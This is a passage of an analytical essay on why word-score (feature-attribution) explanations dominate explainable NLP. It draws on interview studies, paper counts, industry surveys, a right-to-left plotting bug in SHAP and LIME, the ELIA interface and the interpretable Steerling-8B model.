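Organisation F, an insurer, wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar drivers in the past. It tried using influence functions to find the past customers with the most influence on each prediction. The calculation was too slow to use with customers. When the company ran it anyway, many of the most influential drivers were outliers that ranked highly for everyone, so they would not have shown customers how similar drivers were priced.

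More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding influential training data, but only one had deployed them. Problems with the method therefore explain the small number of example-based deployments better than a lack of interest in training examples does.

### Counts of research papers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni write that input-based explanations are the most popular approach in most NLP tasks, citing only the interview study. That study is weak support for a claim about language because it also covers finance, healthcare and video of drivers' faces, and much of its data is tabular.

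Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, provide better evidence, at least about research. They sorted 50 papers, mostly from seven years of the main NLP conferences, by the main technique in each:

| Technique | Papers |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | 29 |
| Surrogate model, such as LIME's linear model | 8 |
| Rules, trees or programs | 7 |
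| Similar examples | 3 |
| Steps by which the system derived its answer | 3 |

Of the 50 papers, 33 presented their results as highlights, including four that used surrogate models. In 22 of the 29 papers on feature importance, the scores came from the model itself, often from its attention weights, whose faithfulness Jain and Wallace disputed. The scheme has no category for adversarial changes, so its counts don't cover all four families.

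Most of the 15 debugging studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed also use input-based explanations, but the choice of explanation often depends on the fault being studied. Ten of the studies worked with natural artefacts in the data, such as the header words in newsgroup messages, which word scores can show directly. Three studied wrong labels, and all three used training examples as explanations and simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people. Input-based explanations would make up a smaller share if researchers had studied wrong labels as often as artefacts.

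Some of the papers behind such counts hardly use the explanations. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP papers, for work on fairness that cited any of a long list of explanation methods, including influence functions, anchors and adversarial rules. Only a handful had applied a method to find or investigate a bias, and all of them had chosen feature attribution. All but one used it only to illustrate a point with a few examples. One of these papers ran SHAP on two texts.

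The largest count is more recent. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) retrieved over 14,000 papers and used a language model to select and classify about 2,000 relevant ones. Its answers agreed with those of human experts more than 90 per cent of the time. Papers outside NLP, in fields such as medicine and social science, tended to use SHAP and LIME, but nearly half used explanations in natural language, a share that had grown substantially since large language models arrived. This category includes written reasoning, but also passages copied from the input, which are close to highlights. Even so, word scores probably dominate work on language less than they did in 2020.

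### Surveys and software

Surveys of companies mostly ask about AI in general. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75 per cent of the firms surveyed used AI. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, 81 per cent of respondents that used AI used an explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. Only 17 per cent of AI uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models, so the answers probably describe models that process tables of customer data more than models that read text.

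Software popularity is another possible measure. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, call SHAP and LIME the two most widely adopted methods and chart how many stars users have given ten methods on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The chart comes from an earlier paper, *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025), which found that SHAP and LIME had the most stars and that both totals were still rising. Salih and colleagues interpret stars as a sign of appreciation and use, but add that people use the two methods "particularly with tabular data".

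A star shows that somebody liked a project or wanted to find it again, but not whether they ever ran the software or used it on text. Older projects have also had more time to collect stars. Downloads are a closer measure of use, but many happen automatically, when a machine reinstalls a package or installs it because another program needs it. Neither number shows whether anyone read an explanation or found a fault with it.

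Zia and Malik also report a defect in SHAP and LIME plots. Both tools pass their word labels to a plotting library that until recently assumed text runs from left to right. As a result, letters in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu appeared in the wrong order, and letters that should be joined were separated in all but Hebrew. Zia and Malik used text recognition software to read 200 words per language from the plots. The character error rate ranged from 82 per cent for Arabic to 98 per cent for Urdu.

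A new version of the library, released in mid-2026, lowered the rate to about 1 per cent for Arabic and Persian and to roughly the limit of the recognition software for the other two languages. Some developers had already noticed the problem and shared a workaround, which failed for Urdu. But research papers had hardly mentioned it, although hundreds of millions of people read these languages. Evidently, two very popular tools could produce unreadable explanations for years without many researchers objecting.

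### Why people choose word scores

Danilevsky and colleagues suggest that attention weights became so common in NLP because words mean something to readers, so a score for "dull" is easier to interpret than a score for an abstract feature. But anchors, edited reviews and training examples also consist of words. Highlights differ from these because they add almost nothing to read, since colour shows where to look in text that is already on the screen. Influential training examples give the reader several more texts to study.

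Word scores also don't require the training data, at least when they come from gradients or deletion, though SHAP usually needs a sample of inputs to represent an average case. This matters to a company that buys a model from someone else. It is an advantage over influence functions, but not over anchors or adversarial changes, which can also work without training data. Access to data also wasn't the obstacle at Organisation F, which had its own customer records and still couldn't use the results.

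Ease of computation explains the popularity of some methods better than others. Danilevsky and colleagues point out that standard software computes plain gradients with a single command. LIME, however, can take as long as finding an anchor. Shapley values were the most common kind of feature importance in the interviews, although even approximating them is slow. Organisation A chose them even though Salih and colleagues describe LIME as much faster than SHAP.

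Calderon and Reichart think that researchers outside NLP choose SHAP and LIME because the software is easy to use. This fits the evidence, since these researchers study patients or voters and have little reason to program an explanation method themselves. In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues found that free software for counterfactuals either worked only for certain types of model or needed access to the model's internals. Good software also attracts users for reasons unrelated to the quality of its explanations. Salih and colleagues note that most developers check how many stars a project has before using it, so a popular tool becomes more popular. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which some people trusted explanations too much because the tools were public and widely used and produced attractive pictures.

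The last reason is that word scores make it easy to collect feedback. People can cross out an irrelevant word without knowing anything about machine learning, and seven of the 15 debugging studies asked for feedback on words or their scores. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a suggestion by Ghai and colleagues that researchers prefer text classification because participants without training can understand the explanations and respond to them. The feedback isn't always good, though. Ghai and colleagues also found that people concentrate on the few words that surprise them most and are bad at correcting weights. In Stumpf and colleagues' second experiment, feedback on keywords made the classifier worse. Easy feedback also matters mainly in research. The engineers in the interviews mostly used explanations to check models before release, and didn't need a simple way for other people to respond.

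Word scores take little compute and don't require the training data, which helps explain why influence functions are rarely used, but not why anchors are. Readable highlights and good software therefore explain more of the dominance of word scores than the other reasons do.

### Convenience is not usefulness

All five reasons concern how easy word scores are to produce, read or respond to, and none is evidence that the scores help anyone find faults. The organisations' own tests provide little evidence either. In three of the six deployments of feature importance, the organisations judged explanations by completeness, meaning whether the scores add up to the change in output. Shapley values and integrated gradients do this by design, so the test can detect a poor approximation but not an unhelpful explanation. None of the criteria in the table measures whether moderators made better decisions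 or engineers found more faults.

Many organisations treated expert judgement as the truth and compared explanations with it. A mismatch can help engineers find a shortcut the model has learned, but it can also lead them to discard the explanation, as Organisation A did with LIME. Explanations had an even smaller role in some companies. One research scientist said that managers strongly promoted explainability and that it sometimes became a box to tick.

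The best evidence in the interviews that highlights are useful comes from Organisation B, which analyses videos of drivers. It trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks, which often occur together. Highlights showed that the second model also relied on the mouth instead of the cheeks. The engineers could recognise this shortcut because they knew which part of the face the model should use. They could review the highlights for one video, but not for 100 million frames, and averaging highlights across videos produced nothing meaningful.

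For text, the evidence is more mixed. Word scores helped crowd workers repair the newsgroup classifier, but didn't clearly help students predict a film-review classifier's outputs. The wide use of word scores is not evidence that a highlight is correct, though choosing them for convenience can still be reasonable, since a quick check that sometimes finds a fault is better than a thorough one that nobody has time for.

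### Long prompts and generated answers

A classifier gives one answer, so each word in the input needs one score. A language model that writes text chooses one token at a time, and each token of the prompt can have a different score for each token of the answer. A 20-word review with a single label needs 20 scores, while a 1,000-token prompt with a 300-token answer needs 300,000. Tokens that are only fragments of words also mean less to a reader than a whole word such as "dull".

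*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, February 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that displays such scores as a heatmap, a grid with one coloured cell for each pair of tokens. It explains the answers of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. It also searches the training data for documents similar to the prompt, so it combines input-based and example-based explanations. Two further pages analyse the model's internal states. Most of the charts come with a paragraph written by a second, larger model to help people who can't interpret them.

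Eighteen computer science students tested ELIA. The heatmap had the lowest score for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5, and in interviews the students called heatmaps confusing. A three-dimensional plot that placed the prompt among different kinds of task had a median of 5 for clarity. Danilevsky and colleagues wrote in 2020 that many types of user can easily understand highlights. That may be true of a coloured sentence, but a grid of token pairs is much harder to read. A study of one interface with 18 students can't show how common the problem is.

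Even the novice students averaged 95 per cent on the comprehension questions. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations reduced the advantage of experience. But no students answered the questions without those explanations, and the novices scored so high that experienced students had little room to do better.

The written paragraphs can also make a weak explanation sound convincing. ELIA checks them by splitting them into claims and comparing each with the data, and 56 of 61 claims about integrated gradients passed. One that passed was that the word "of" linked "capital" to "France" and ensured the answer "Paris". It passed because the average score for "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08, but that score doesn't show that the word linked anything. The similar documents have a comparable weakness, since ELIA finds them by resemblance and doesn't test whether they influenced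 the answer.

Another approach is to build explanations into the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs presented in August 2026. They argue that ordinary methods explain models that were not trained to be explainable, and that word scores often measure sensitivity to tiny changes rather than the effect of changes that matter to people. Steerling-8B can trace any part of its answer to tokens in the prompt, concepts and training data.

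The design removes two of the technical problems with word scores. LIME deletes words to measure their effect, which creates inputs unlike anything in training. This model is trained to fill in hidden tokens, so hiding a word doesn't cause that problem. The model also passes information through a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts before it chooses a token. The score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from a remainder that they don't cover. Developers can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

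The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average of open models of similar size that were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations on performance, because the models differ in other ways. Guide Labs also trained models with and without concepts at different sizes, and reports that concepts lowered performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with model size. These are Guide Labs' own measurements.

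Like completeness, an exact sum shows that no contribution is missing from the total, but not that a concept's label correctly describes what that part of the model responds to. Some of the output also passes through the remainder, for which the reader has no labels. Steerling-8B, like ELIA, retrieves training data by similarity, not by influence.

ELIA and Steerling-8B weaken several of the old reasons for relying on word scores. Both come with a searchable index of training data, so users no longer have to obtain and process the data themselves. With Steerling-8B, they can also give feedback by adjusting a concept instead of crossing out words. Word scores still have the advantage of ready-made software. ELIA computes its heatmaps with Inseq, an existing toolkit for word scores, while its training-data search depends on OLMo's developers having published their data. For a closed model,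 outsiders can still delete words and compare the answers, or ask the model to explain its answer. Asking takes even less effort than computing word scores, which may be one reason natural-language explanations have spread so quickly.
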